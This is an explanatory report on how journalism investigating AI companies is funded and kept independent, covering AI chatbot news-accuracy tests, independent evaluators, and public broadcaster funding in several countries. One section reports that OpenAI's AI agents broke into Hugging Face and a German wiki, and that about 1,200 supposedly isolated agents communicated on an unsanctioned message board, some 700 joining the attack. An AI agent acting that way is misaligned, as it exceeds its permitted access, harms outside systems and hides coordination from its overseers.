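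Other outlets had already described chatbots behaving badly, as the Online Journalism Awards entry for the series acknowledges. Horwitz established that Meta had chosen to permit this behaviour, and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had overruled safety staff who warned about vulnerable users. An outside tester can show that a chatbot flirts with a child's account, but showing that the company approved requires its internal rules. That matters to a court or a regulator because the company then has to defend a decision and can't just apologise for a fault. Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was genuine, and removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters sent questions.

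Horwitz had already broken the Facebook Papers story, also based on leaked documents, at *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. Reuters could afford to keep him on the subject because it sells its news to other publishers and, under a long contract, to a financial data company, so its income depends little on how many people click on one story.

Public bodies and campaigners reuse this kind of work, but a newsroom's income doesn't reflect that use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a public register of AI incidents that relies on news articles. One machine-written entry, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (OECD, 2026), mentions regulatory and corporate responses to the Reuters series. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that two non-profit watchdogs drew on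 media coverage, legal documents and insiders' accounts for a critical dossier, "The OpenAI Files".

### Agents that broke into outside systems

The press played a smaller part in investigating the most alarming events of 2026. In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest account came from two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, after OpenAI let them examine its internal records. A reporter outside the company could not have counted the agents involved. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

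OpenAI itself alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). But the company had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and it said nothing until independent researchers revealed the episode. Those researchers were neither reporters nor evaluators working under an agreement. Reporters then publicised the delay widely, and OpenAI conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosure.

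In the autumn, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Press coverage may have sped up these actions, but the authorities would probably have responded to a break-in on that scale without it. The exit agreements and Meta's rules are stronger evidence for the value of independent reporting, because the companies had strong reasons to keep them private.

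### How well AI assistants answer questions about the news

Fact-checkers and broadcasters also test AI products directly. The largest such test came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions drawn from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

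A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. A factual error counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

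The headline rate hides large differences between products. In this table, the last two columns come from the study's published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall but made the fewest significant factual errors. Its answers usually failed because the sources were missing, wrong or didn't support the claim. Without Gemini, the overall failure rate would have been about 34 per cent instead of 45. About 17 per cent of all answers contained a significant factual error, or 20 per cent if misquotation counts too, so the 45 per cent figure is not the share of answers that were false. Even the lower figures are a poor record for anything people use to follow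 the news.

AI assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing issues, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5 per cent of questions, down from 3 per cent in an earlier BBC study.

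The raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since broadcasters stand to lose visits to AI assistants and the EBU campaigns for rules on how AI companies use news. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favouring one product, but they could still have been too hard on all of them. Project teams did recheck every fault marked as significant. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's work may also have inflated sourcing errors, since few members of the public would make that request. The study didn't put the same questions to an ordinary search engine or a human journalist, so it doesn't show whether a person who avoided AI would have been better informed.

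Results also varied by broadcaster. Germany's international broadcaster DW found significant problems in 53 per cent of the answers it rated. At the BBC, the only participant with comparable earlier figures, the share fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds.

The products have changed a great deal since the test. The ChatGPT tested ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced before the study came out in October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the same figures in July 2026, and that 10 per cent of people in a large international survey now used chatbots for news.

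Chatbots have done better in newer tests. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR tested six chatbots and four search engines on foreign propaganda in August 2026, and that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge a false claim. The testers asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

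Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the core falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But several models gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented out-of-date policies as current. Such mistakes can cost people money when they ask what they are entitled to. Neither test repeats the EBU's method, so we can't tell from the figures how far the 45 per cent has fallen.

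AI companies run many tests of their own, and the EBU has asked them to regularly publish error rates for news, by language and country. Outside tests add questions that the company did not choose, but they take a lot of labour. Few commercial newsrooms could spare anything like the 271 journalists involved in this case, most of whom worked for publicly funded broadcasters.

### What the work requires

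Sources who talk to reporters have weak legal protection. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who notes that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. It does not protect them when they go to the press or a private group. An AI researcher who gives a reporter a document may therefore lose their job and perhaps be sued. Newsrooms have to protect sources themselves by providing secure ways to communicate, checking whether a published document could reveal where it came from, and having lawyers ready to resist demands for a source's name.

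Bullock thinks the law probably should not cover disclosures to outside safety groups. This view has some merit, because AI companies hold secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as details of the systems that store their models. A newsroom that receives a large leak needs someone with enough technical knowledge to tell a concealed danger from a security plan, and that person could usually earn far more at an AI company than at a newspaper.

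Time is just as scarce. The EBU study came out more than four months after its last answer was collected, and by then one of the four products had changed its underlying model. Full Fact's daily testing addresses this, but only if someone keeps funding it. Reporting based on leaks takes even longer, because a source at Meta or OpenAI has to decide whom to trust and is unlikely to choose a reporter on a three-month contract.

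### Money from the companies under examination

Newsrooms also need income that the companies they examine can't withdraw, and such income is becoming rarer. Vox Media, then Vox's owner, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI a week after Piper's second story. *Axios* reported that Reuters had been selling news to Meta for use in its chatbot since 2024, so Horwitz was investigating one of his employer's customers.

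Ownership can create a conflict too. *The Washington Post*, which first reported the complaint to the SEC, belonged to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Publishing that story served the owner's interest, so a reader might worry more about how the paper covers Anthropic. Grants from OpenAI and Microsoft have also paid for AI specialists at several American city newspapers through the Lenfest Institute, a non-profit that supports local news. Google, which makes Gemini, also runs much of the software through which publishers sell advertising.

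Vox and Reuters published their stories despite taking money from AI companies, which is some evidence that such money need not silence a newsroom. The evidence is weak, because nobody can count the stories that editors quietly drop. The size of the payment relative to the newsroom's budget probably matters more than whether there is a payment. Reuters has many customers and could do without Meta. A local paper that used an AI company's grant to hire its only technology specialist would find it much harder to investigate the donor. Foundations pay for some AI reporting instead, though they have interests of their own.

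### Evaluators and reporters

METR, which assesses the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, could read internal records at OpenAI. A reporter sees only what a source chooses to pass on and may never learn what the source left out. An evaluator with access is therefore better able than a reporter to answer questions such as how many agents took part in an attack.

The company decides whether to let an evaluator in, and for how long. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which critics said was too little. The terms have since improved. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announces agreements with METR and three other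 groups, which may publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Full Fact cites the chief executive of Microsoft's AI division as arguing that auditors should not be embedded in the companies at all.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 showed how much evaluators depend on goodwill inside a company. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the METR investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mikita Balesni reported being given a similar explanation. OpenAI said all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Nobody outside the company can yet judge which account is right.

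METR declined to comment to NPR. It may have had good reasons, but an organisation that needs OpenAI's permission to do its work is badly placed to discuss a dispute over OpenAI's staff. Reporters did not need that permission, and they published the researchers' accounts, the company's denial and an internal memo that OpenAI supplied. *The Wall Street Journal* had already identified the three researchers, and Bloomberg had reported that some of the information at issue concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which helps the company's case.

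Evaluators' agreements with AI companies also don't cover governments. If the Federal Trade Commission let its inquiry lapse after a call from a politician, METR would have no mandate to find out. A reporter covering the agency might find out, if a newsroom still employed one. The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, evaluators and the press will both hear less from inside OpenAI.

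## Public broadcasters

The EBU's test of AI assistants relied mostly on journalists at public broadcasters, which get their income from a compulsory charge or tax and have a legal duty to inform as well as entertain. An AI company can't withdraw that income, but a government can, or it can choose who spends it.

The BBC licence fee funds drama, sport, music and children's programmes as well as news, so a household that buys a licence to watch football also pays for reporters. Newspapers traditionally subsidised reporting in a similar way, but the licence fee is compulsory.

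### Four routes to the newsroom

A British household needs a television licence, which costs £180 a year, to watch live broadcasts or BBC iPlayer (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). The BBC collects the fee and hands it to the Treasury, and Parliament votes it back as a grant. Ministers set the price, usually for several years at once, within a royal charter that runs for about a decade. They froze it at £159 for two years from April 2022 while annual inflation rose past 10 per cent, which cut the BBC's real income without any vote on its journalism.

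Ministers choose the chair and four other members of the BBC's board of up to fourteen. Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government made chair in 2021, resigned two years later after an inquiry found that he had failed to disclose his involvement in matters surrounding a personal loan to Johnson.

German residents pay €18.36 a month per dwelling, whether or not it contains a television. A joint collection office sends the money straight to the broadcasters, so it never enters a state budget. The fee raised about €8.72 billion in 2025, including a small share for media regulators, according to dpa-AFX's *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). The broadcasters submit their plans to an independent commission of experts (KEF), which works out how much money they need and recommends a rate. All sixteen states then have to approve the rate.

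One state can therefore block a rise. Saxony-Anhalt did so in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court overrode it the following year. In 2024 several states refused an increase to €18.94, and the national broadcasters ARD and ZDF went back to the court. KEF has since lowered its recommendation to €18.64, starting in 2027, but the states have not adopted that either (SatelliFax, *Karlsruhe verschiebt Urteil zum Rundfunkbeitrag erneut*, 2026). The judges now have to decide whether KEF may lower its own recommendation and whether states violate broadcasters' constitutional freedom by ignoring it (Jäckel, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz*, 2026).

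The disputed 58 cents a month is about €275 million a year at 2025 income levels. The court expects to rule in early 2027, more than two years after the complaint. This delay is a drawback of the German safeguard, although KEF's lower second figure suggests that the broadcasters did not need all of the original increase.

The councils that supervise German public broadcasters include delegates from churches, trade unions, sports associations, parties and governments. In 2009 conservative politicians on ZDF's administrative council blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The Constitutional Court responded in 2014 by limiting politicians and officials to a third of the seats.

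Finland funds its public broadcaster, Yle, with a tax that the law reserves for that purpose. Individuals pay 2.5 per cent of their income above a threshold, up to about €160 a year. The tax office collects the money, which reaches Yle through a special fund. Parliament normally raises the sum each year in line with an index, but a 2024 deal between parties suspended these increases for three years as part of savings worth €66 million.

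Parliament also elects the council that appoints Yle's board, and most of the council's members are politicians. Yle nonetheless has a strong reputation for independence, with one notable lapse. In 2016 the prime minister, Juha Sipilä, sent a Yle reporter a string of emails about a story on a state-backed mine that had placed an order with his relatives' company. Yle's editors held back further coverage, even though nobody had cut the broadcaster's budget. Several journalists resigned, and the Finnish press council ruled that Yle had restricted its reporting under pressure.

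The United States paid for public broadcasting out of general taxation. Congress approved funding two years in advance for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit that passed most of it to local stations. The president nominated CPB's nine directors and the Senate confirmed them. No more than five could belong to the same party.

| Design | Who sets the amount | For how long | Who appoints the board | How politicians can cut it | Yearly income per head |
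|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee (Britain) | Ministers | Several years at a time | Ministers choose five of up to fourteen members | Freeze the price or add unfunded duties | About £55 |
| Household charge (Germany) | Sixteen states, on expert advice | Usually four years | Councils of civic and political delegates | One state refuses a rise | About €104 |
| Earmarked tax (Finland) | Parliament | Yearly, by index | A council that Parliament elects | Suspend the index | Just over €100 |
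| General budget (United States, to 2025) | Congress | Two years ahead | President and Senate | Cancel the money by simple majority | About $1.57 |

Norway and Denmark have also moved from licence fees to general taxation. Denmark cut its main broadcaster's budget by about a fifth at the same time, which shows that changing the source of funding can also reopen debate over the amount.

### The BBC's next charter

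The BBC's current charter expires at the end of 2027. In October 2026 the House of Commons committee responsible for media called for continued universal funding, an end to political appointments to the board, and a new duty to combat misinformation (UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026)). A House of Lords committee had already warned ministers that any extra duties would require either more money or an admission that the BBC would do less elsewhere (UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026)).

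Fewer people are paying the BBC licence fee. Under one proposal reported by *The Sunday Times*, subscribers to Netflix, Disney+ and similar services would have to buy a licence too. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this could raise another £1.6 billion a year at the current price (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). That is more than two-fifths of the £3.8 billion the licence raised in 2024–25.

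More than 600,000 people have signed a petition against the idea. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, argues that families who prefer Netflix to the BBC should be free to choose it. That is a reasonable objection to paying for drama they don't watch, but a weaker one to paying for investigations, which can benefit people who never see them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that everyone benefits from the BBC to some degree and that he had not made a decision. Matt Brittin, the BBC's director-general, told another committee that keeping the present model would lead to a "spiral of decline", Hibbs reports.

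The BBC can't solve its funding problems through savings alone. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, has warned that further savings could weaken the corporation's data and cyber capability and delay the replacement of old technology, according to *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings* (Priestley, 2026). A newsroom that wants to test AI systems needs people with much the same skills as data specialists.

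The BBC also faces pressure unrelated to the licence fee. Its director-general and its head of news resigned in November 2025 over a documentary that had misleadingly spliced together parts of a speech by Donald Trump, who then sued for $10 billion. The BBC's large, secure income did not prevent this error, but it does give the BBC a better chance than a small publisher of surviving the lawsuit.

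### The closure of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to keep federal officials from influencing programmes. CPB gave grants to about 1,500 local radio and television stations, which made their own editorial decisions and paid the national networks NPR and PBS for programmes. Congress approved the money two years ahead to protect stations from annual political disputes.

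Despite these protections, Congress can rescind, or cancel, money it has already approved, and a rescission requested by the president needs only a simple majority in each house. President Trump, who accused NPR and PBS of bias, asked for one in June 2025. In July Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion, CPB's funding for the next two years. Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski were the only Republican senators to vote against it, according to Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding*. CPB's budget for the 2025 fiscal year was $535 million, a small item in federal spending, as TV Technology's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to Shut Down* notes.

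NPR and PBS, the networks that politicians had complained about, lost less than the local stations did. They get most of their money from non-federal sources, whereas federal grants made up more than 90 per cent of the income of stations such as KCUW in Pendleton, Oregon, and KUHB in St. Paul, Alaska, according to Axios' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to shut down*. WFPL in Louisville, Kentucky, relied on CPB for only about 6 per cent of its income, and emergency gifts soon filled the gap. About a third of CPB's money had gone to rural stations.

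CPB announced on 1 August 2025 that it would close, and it dismissed most of its staff at the end of September. In January 2026 its board moved to dissolve the corporation. CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) reports that the board feared a dormant CPB could become a tool for political manipulation. Trump appointees had already taken over the agency that oversees Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Rodney Benson, a media scholar at New York University, thought it made sense for CPB to shut down before someone in the administration took control. Josh Shepperd, a historian of public broadcasting, called the closure "catastrophic" because it removed the body through which a later Congress could have resumed payments.

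CPB also did jobs that individual stations now have to do or buy for themselves. It negotiated music licences for all of them, helped pay for the system that links them and carries emergency alerts, and helped them comply with broadcasting rules. Shepperd expects some stations to break those rules within two or three years, and they could lose their broadcasting licences as a result.

Beroza's *A Year After Defunding* reports that stations shed nearly 600 local jobs between the vote on 18 July 2025 and the following spring, and that some cut more than half their staff. A few newsrooms had one reporter left to cover a large rural area. Stations cancelled long-running public affairs programmes and reduced coverage of local government, crop reports and community events. They also postponed repairs, adding to a backlog that CPB had put at more than $300 million in 2017. One station closed in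 December 2025, and supporters were trying to save two others.

Beroza wrote for Protect My Public Media, a campaign to restore the money, but the job count comes from Semipublic, an independent newsletter about the industry. The count does not separate the effect of the cut from older trends. Radio audiences were already shrinking, and the Washington station WAMU had abandoned its local news site DCist before Congress acted. The cut is still the most likely main cause, given its timing and the stations' dependence on federal money. Semipublic's author, Alex Curley, has estimated that about 15 per cent of local stations could close within three years, so most of the damage may still be to come.

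Investigative work lost money too. GBH, the Boston producer of the documentary series *Frontline*, had to make quick cuts because Congress had cancelled funds already allocated. *Frontline* had been examining AI since at least 2019, when it broadcast a two-hour film on the technology's effects on work, privacy and international rivalry. A town station with one reporter would not have investigated OpenAI, but it might have covered a nearby data centre's planning application, which few other newsrooms will do.

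### Capture by appointment in Hungary

Hungary's former government gained control of public broadcasting without depriving it of money. After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, parliament gave a new Media Council power over the sector and elected only the ruling party's nominees to it, for nine-year terms. The council influenced who ran the fund that employed public media's journalists. CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026), from a European research centre on media pluralism, describes the council as formally autonomous but, in the view of outside observers, under government control. Long terms normally protect officials from the government in power, but here they protected that government's loyalists from the next one.

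Hungary's main public news channel, M1, reached rural areas where people used the internet less and support for Orbán was strongest. Private owners loyal to Orbán controlled most of the remaining media, according to CJR's *Hungary got a fresh start*. DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026) calls the disinformation on Hungary's public channels unique in the European Union.

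Orbán lost the election in April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Tisza submitted a media bill on 12 June (Reuters' *Hungary's Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (2026)), and parliament passed it eleven days later. On 7 July M1 replaced its programmes for almost four hours with a black screen and a message that began, "State media cannot lie. We apologise for having done so for years." The channel broadcast no news until 20 August (CEETV's *Hungarian public news back on air after media reforms* (2026)).

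Hungary's new media law creates a board to oversee public media's independence and finances. Governing parties, opposition parties and media organisations each nominate three of its nine members, and the broadcaster's leaders are chosen through open competitions, according to Insight Hungary's *Hungary passes law dismantling Orban's public media system* (2026). A government therefore needs at least two votes besides those of its own nominees to control the board. How hard that is will depend on who decides which media organisations can nominate members. Ilona Kocsi, president of the National Association of Hungarian Journalists, wanted professionals to hold a majority, Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026) reports.

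Magyar's government used some of the same methods as its predecessor. Its law ended the terms of the Media Council's head and members early, according to Daily News Hungary's *Magyar government changes public media*, and parliament held no public consultation. The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, still welcomed the law as an important first step (IPI's *Hungary* (2026)). The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) urges the government to move beyond quick fixes, which seems right. Leaving Orbán's appointees in place until their terms ran out would have prolonged political capture for years, but each new majority that clears out the broadcaster makes it easier for the next one to do the same.

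Poland's nationalist government turned the state broadcaster TVP into a partisan outlet after 2015. When a new coalition took office in December 2023, it dismissed the management and took TVP's news channel off the air. The president, an ally of the old government, vetoed the broadcaster's funding, and the culture minister put the company into liquidation so that he could keep running it.

### The European Media Freedom Act

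The European Union has tried to protect public broadcasters from both kinds of pressure by law. Article 5 of its European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since 8 August 2025 (Lacourt, 2025, *The European Media Freedom Act becomes applicable*), covers these broadcasters. Governments must appoint managers or management boards through open procedures, with criteria set in advance and terms long enough to protect their independence. They may dismiss a manager early only in exceptional cases, and the manager can challenge the decision in court. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable, and governments must decide it through a procedure established in advance.

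These rules would cover much of what has gone wrong elsewhere. A sudden rescission like the American one would be hard to reconcile with predictable funding, and a ruling party could not openly dismiss a broadcaster's head for falling out of favour. But "adequate" and "predictable" leave a lot of room for argument. An annual sum from the state budget could qualify if a formula protected it, while a licence fee frozen for years might not.

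The European Commission is mainly responsible for enforcing the Act. It can open infringement proceedings against a member state and eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice, but this can take years. Because the Act applies directly in every member state, a dismissed manager or an underfunded broadcaster may also be able to rely on it in a national court, which could be faster. *EU Media Freedom Act* (2025), by the British research firm Enders Analysis, calls the Act "toothless". *Media Freedom Report 2026* (2026), by the civil liberties network Liberties, found that the Commission had been repeating most of its media recommendations for years with little impact.

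The Commission opened proceedings against Orbán's government in December 2025 for several breaches of the Act. Bonini (2026) reports in *RAI, nuovi avvertimenti all'Italia* that the Commission warned Italy in September 2026 that it could do the same over the public broadcaster RAI. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the new Hungarian system is also under review because it ended executives' existing terms as well as introducing open selection.

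The Czech Republic may provide the clearest test of the funding rule. Its government wants to abolish the television and radio fees and pay Czech Television and Czech Radio from the state budget. The lower house backed the bill at first reading on 24 October 2026, and staff at both broadcasters went on strike on 3 November. Zachová (2026) reports in *Komise zkoumá plány vlády na financování veřejnoprávních médií* that the Commission had already written to Prague and was assessing the reply. The change was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the broadcasters could be operating under the new system long before any court decides whether it is lawful.

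The Act does not protect public broadcasters in Britain. Enders Analysis describes the BBC as the Act's blueprint, but only British law governs the appointments that MPs want to end and the funding decision now before ministers.

### What researchers have measured

Legal protection seems to help public broadcasters stay independent. *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2010) compared 36 broadcasters, measuring independence by how often chief executives left their posts and how often they left soon after a change of government. Broadcasters with stronger legal safeguards tended to be more independent. This measure could miss political capture under a long-lasting government, because a chief executive who pleases the government keeps the job.

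*Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) examines the Italian public broadcaster RAI before and after Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won the 2001 election. The main public channel's news moved to the right. Right-leaning viewers watched more of it, while some left-leaning viewers switched to another RAI channel that the left still controlled. Following one broadcaster over time rules out many of the differences between countries that weaken a comparison like Hanretty's. The switching also suggests that viewers can partly protect themselves from capture if they have an alternative to watch.

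*Funding Democracy* (2021), by the American media scholars Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard, compared public media in 33 countries with those countries' scores on a widely used index of democratic health. Countries with generous, secure funding and strong protection for broadcasters' independence generally scored higher. Spending per head ranged from about $3 in the United States to about $142 in Germany, with Britain at about $81 and Norway at about $111. The American figure includes state and city contributions as well as the federal grant.

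Neff and Pickard's correlation can't establish that public media made those countries more democratic. Rich countries with high trust in government may choose both to fund broadcasters well and to leave them alone. Causation can also run in reverse, as it did in Hungary, where the government took over the broadcaster as part of weakening democracy. With only 33 countries, researchers can't control for every difference between countries such as Norway and Botswana.

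Curran, Iyengar and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of four countries for *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009). Danes and Finns answered 62 to 67 per cent of questions on serious news correctly, Britons 59 per cent and Americans 40 per cent. The gap between more and less educated people was also widest in the United States. Schools, newspapers and national politics differ between these countries too, so the study can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from broadcasting.

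*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) matched viewers of public news in six countries with viewers of commercial news in the same country who were similar on measured characteristics. Watching public news was associated with greater knowledge overall, but not equally in every country. The difference appeared to depend on the broadcaster's legal independence, its share of public funding and its audience. Matching can't account for traits the survey didn't measure, and curiosity about politics could lead people both to choose public news and to know more.

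Publishers complain that free public news takes their readers and subscribers. *Public Radio in the United States* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) found that in large cities, public stations displaced commercial ones playing classical music and, to a lesser extent, jazz. It found no such effect in small markets, where commercial stations would not have offered those formats anyway. If news follows the same pattern, the funding Congress withdrew from rural stations was the least likely to displace commercial outlets.

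The evidence on news is weaker but mostly reassuring. *Crowding out* (Sehl, Fletcher and Picard, 2020) compared European Union countries and found little sign that commercial television companies earned less, or that people paid less for online news, where public broadcasters were stronger. But national averages could hide harm to particular publishers, such as regional papers. The Cairncross Review, a 2019 inquiry for the British government into the future of journalism, asked the regulator Ofcom to look more closely at this risk.

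The American closure may eventually produce better evidence than any of these studies. Stations relied on CPB for anywhere from 6 per cent to more than 90 per cent of their funding. Researchers could compare places before and after the cut, as Gao, Lee and Murphy did with newspaper closures, to see what happened to local knowledge, government borrowing costs and private news. They would have to account for the most dependent stations being in the poorest and most remote places.

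### BBC Verify

In May 2023 the BBC launched BBC Verify, a verification unit of about 60 journalists, many of them from existing teams. They establish where and when videos were filmed, compare satellite images, analyse data and test politicians' claims, and they explain their methods to the audience. In June 2025 the unit launched a live page where it posts its checks throughout the day. During that month's war between Israel and Iran, it found AI-generated videos of supposed attacks, the three most popular of which had together drawn more than 100 million views.

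BBC Verify costs little by the BBC's standards. If each journalist cost £100,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is probably too high, the unit would cost £6 million a year, or about 28p of every £180 licence fee. Because it drew on existing teams, some of its work would have been done without it.

Stephen Cushion, a journalism researcher at Cardiff University, reviewed BBC Verify's work in *BBC Verify largely factchecks international stories* (2025) and found that it concentrated on events abroad and gave much less attention to claims in British politics. This could reflect demand, since wars produce a lot of doubtful footage. Focusing on foreign stories is also safer for a broadcaster whose income British ministers set, although nobody has shown that this is the reason. A minister's claim about how well the government supervises AI companies would fall in the area Verify covers least.

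## Grants, tax credits and vouchers for newsrooms

Most newspapers and news websites belong to companies or charities and receive no licence fee funding. A government that wants to support their reporting must decide which ones to fund. It can write a formula into law, ask a panel to choose among applications, or give citizens vouchers to spend on news. Each method gives the choice to different people, and so creates a different way to influence the reporting.

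### Canada's tax credit on journalists' pay

Canada gives newsrooms a refundable tax credit for part of what they pay their journalists, so a newsroom that makes a loss and owes no tax receives it in cash. The credit began in 2019 at 25 per cent of the first C$55,000 of each journalist's annual salary. It now covers 35 per cent of the first C$85,000, or at most C$29,750.

The higher rate was due to expire at the end of 2026. Scire's *A government that ‘gets it’* (2026) reports that the government's November budget would keep it through 2028 and open the credit to radio and television newsrooms. Parliament still has to pass the budget, but the governing party has a majority. The extension would cost C$501 million over five years and C$85 million a year after that, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters* (2026).

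Here is what one reporter costs a newsroom, leaving aside pension and insurance contributions:

| Salary | Credit at 35% | Cost after credit | Cost if the rate fell to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$60,000 | C$21,000 | C$39,000 | C$45,000 |
| C$85,000 | C$29,750 | C$55,250 | C$63,750 |
| C$130,000 | C$29,750 | C$100,250 | C$108,750 |

Because of the cap, the credit covers a smaller share of higher salaries. A newsroom that paid C$130,000 to someone who could test AI systems would get back 23 per cent of that salary instead of the full 35.

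Under Canada's *Income Tax Act*, a newsroom must subtract other aid for a journalist's salary before calculating the credit. If a grant covers C$40,000 of a C$60,000 salary, the credit applies only to the remaining C$20,000 and comes to C$7,000. Each journalist must average at least 26 hours a week in a job expected to last 40 weeks and spend three-quarters of their time producing original news, which includes verifying facts. The credit therefore pays for months of checking that produce no story, which advertising never directly funded.

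The newsroom itself must get a designation from the tax agency. An independent board advises on whether the newsroom produces original news, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Qualified Canadian journalism organization*. The newsroom must also employ at least two journalists who are at arm's length from its owners, which shuts out many family-run papers. In *Pre-Budget Consultations in Advance of the 2026 Budget* (2026), the publishers' association News Media Canada says it wants the government to relax this rule.

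No minister picks the recipients, so a politician who dislikes a newspaper can't easily cut off only that paper's credit. The government can more easily use the rate to put pressure on publishers, because the 35 per cent rate expires and they must periodically ask the government they cover to renew it. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to the scale of the dependence, since including broadcasters would mean taxpayers cover more than a third of the news labour costs at three large companies, Bell, Corus and Rogers, including the cost of political reporters. A guest commentary in Blacklock's Reporter, an Ottawa news site, criticizes the government for not disclosing what each company receives. This criticism seems fair whatever one thinks of the credit, because readers can't judge a newsroom's independence from a funder without knowing the amount.

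Cartt.ca (2026) reports that 140 companies claimed about C$71 million through the tax credit for 2024. Geist counts just over 3,000 journalists covered, which works out to roughly C$23,000 each. Paul Deegan, who heads News Media Canada, told Scire that the credit is the main thing maintaining newsroom employment, but conceded that the largest employers get the largest share.

The government doesn't appear to have published any evaluation of how many jobs the credit has saved. The cost per job saved depends on how many of the subsidised reporters newsrooms would have kept without it. For 100 reporters earning C$80,000 each, the credit costs C$2.8 million a year. If 35 of them would otherwise have lost their jobs, each job saved costs C$80,000, the same as the salary. If only ten would have lost their jobs, each job saved costs C$280,000. When the credit saves fewer than 35 per cent of the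 jobs it subsidises, it would be cheaper to pay the endangered reporters' whole salaries, if the government could identify them.

California has now copied the idea. From 2027 it will give newsrooms credits based on the number of journalists they employ or hire, according to KPBS's *Newsom signs San Diego lawmaker's bill for local journalism tax credits* (2026). Peck's *California invests in local news* (2026) reports that the credits are projected to be worth more than $200 million over five years, and that Governor Gavin Newsom wants changes to stop the law from subsidising hedge funds, which own several American newspaper chains. Paying for new hires should waste less money than paying for existing staff, unless owners dismiss people and then rehire.

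### Press support in the Nordic countries

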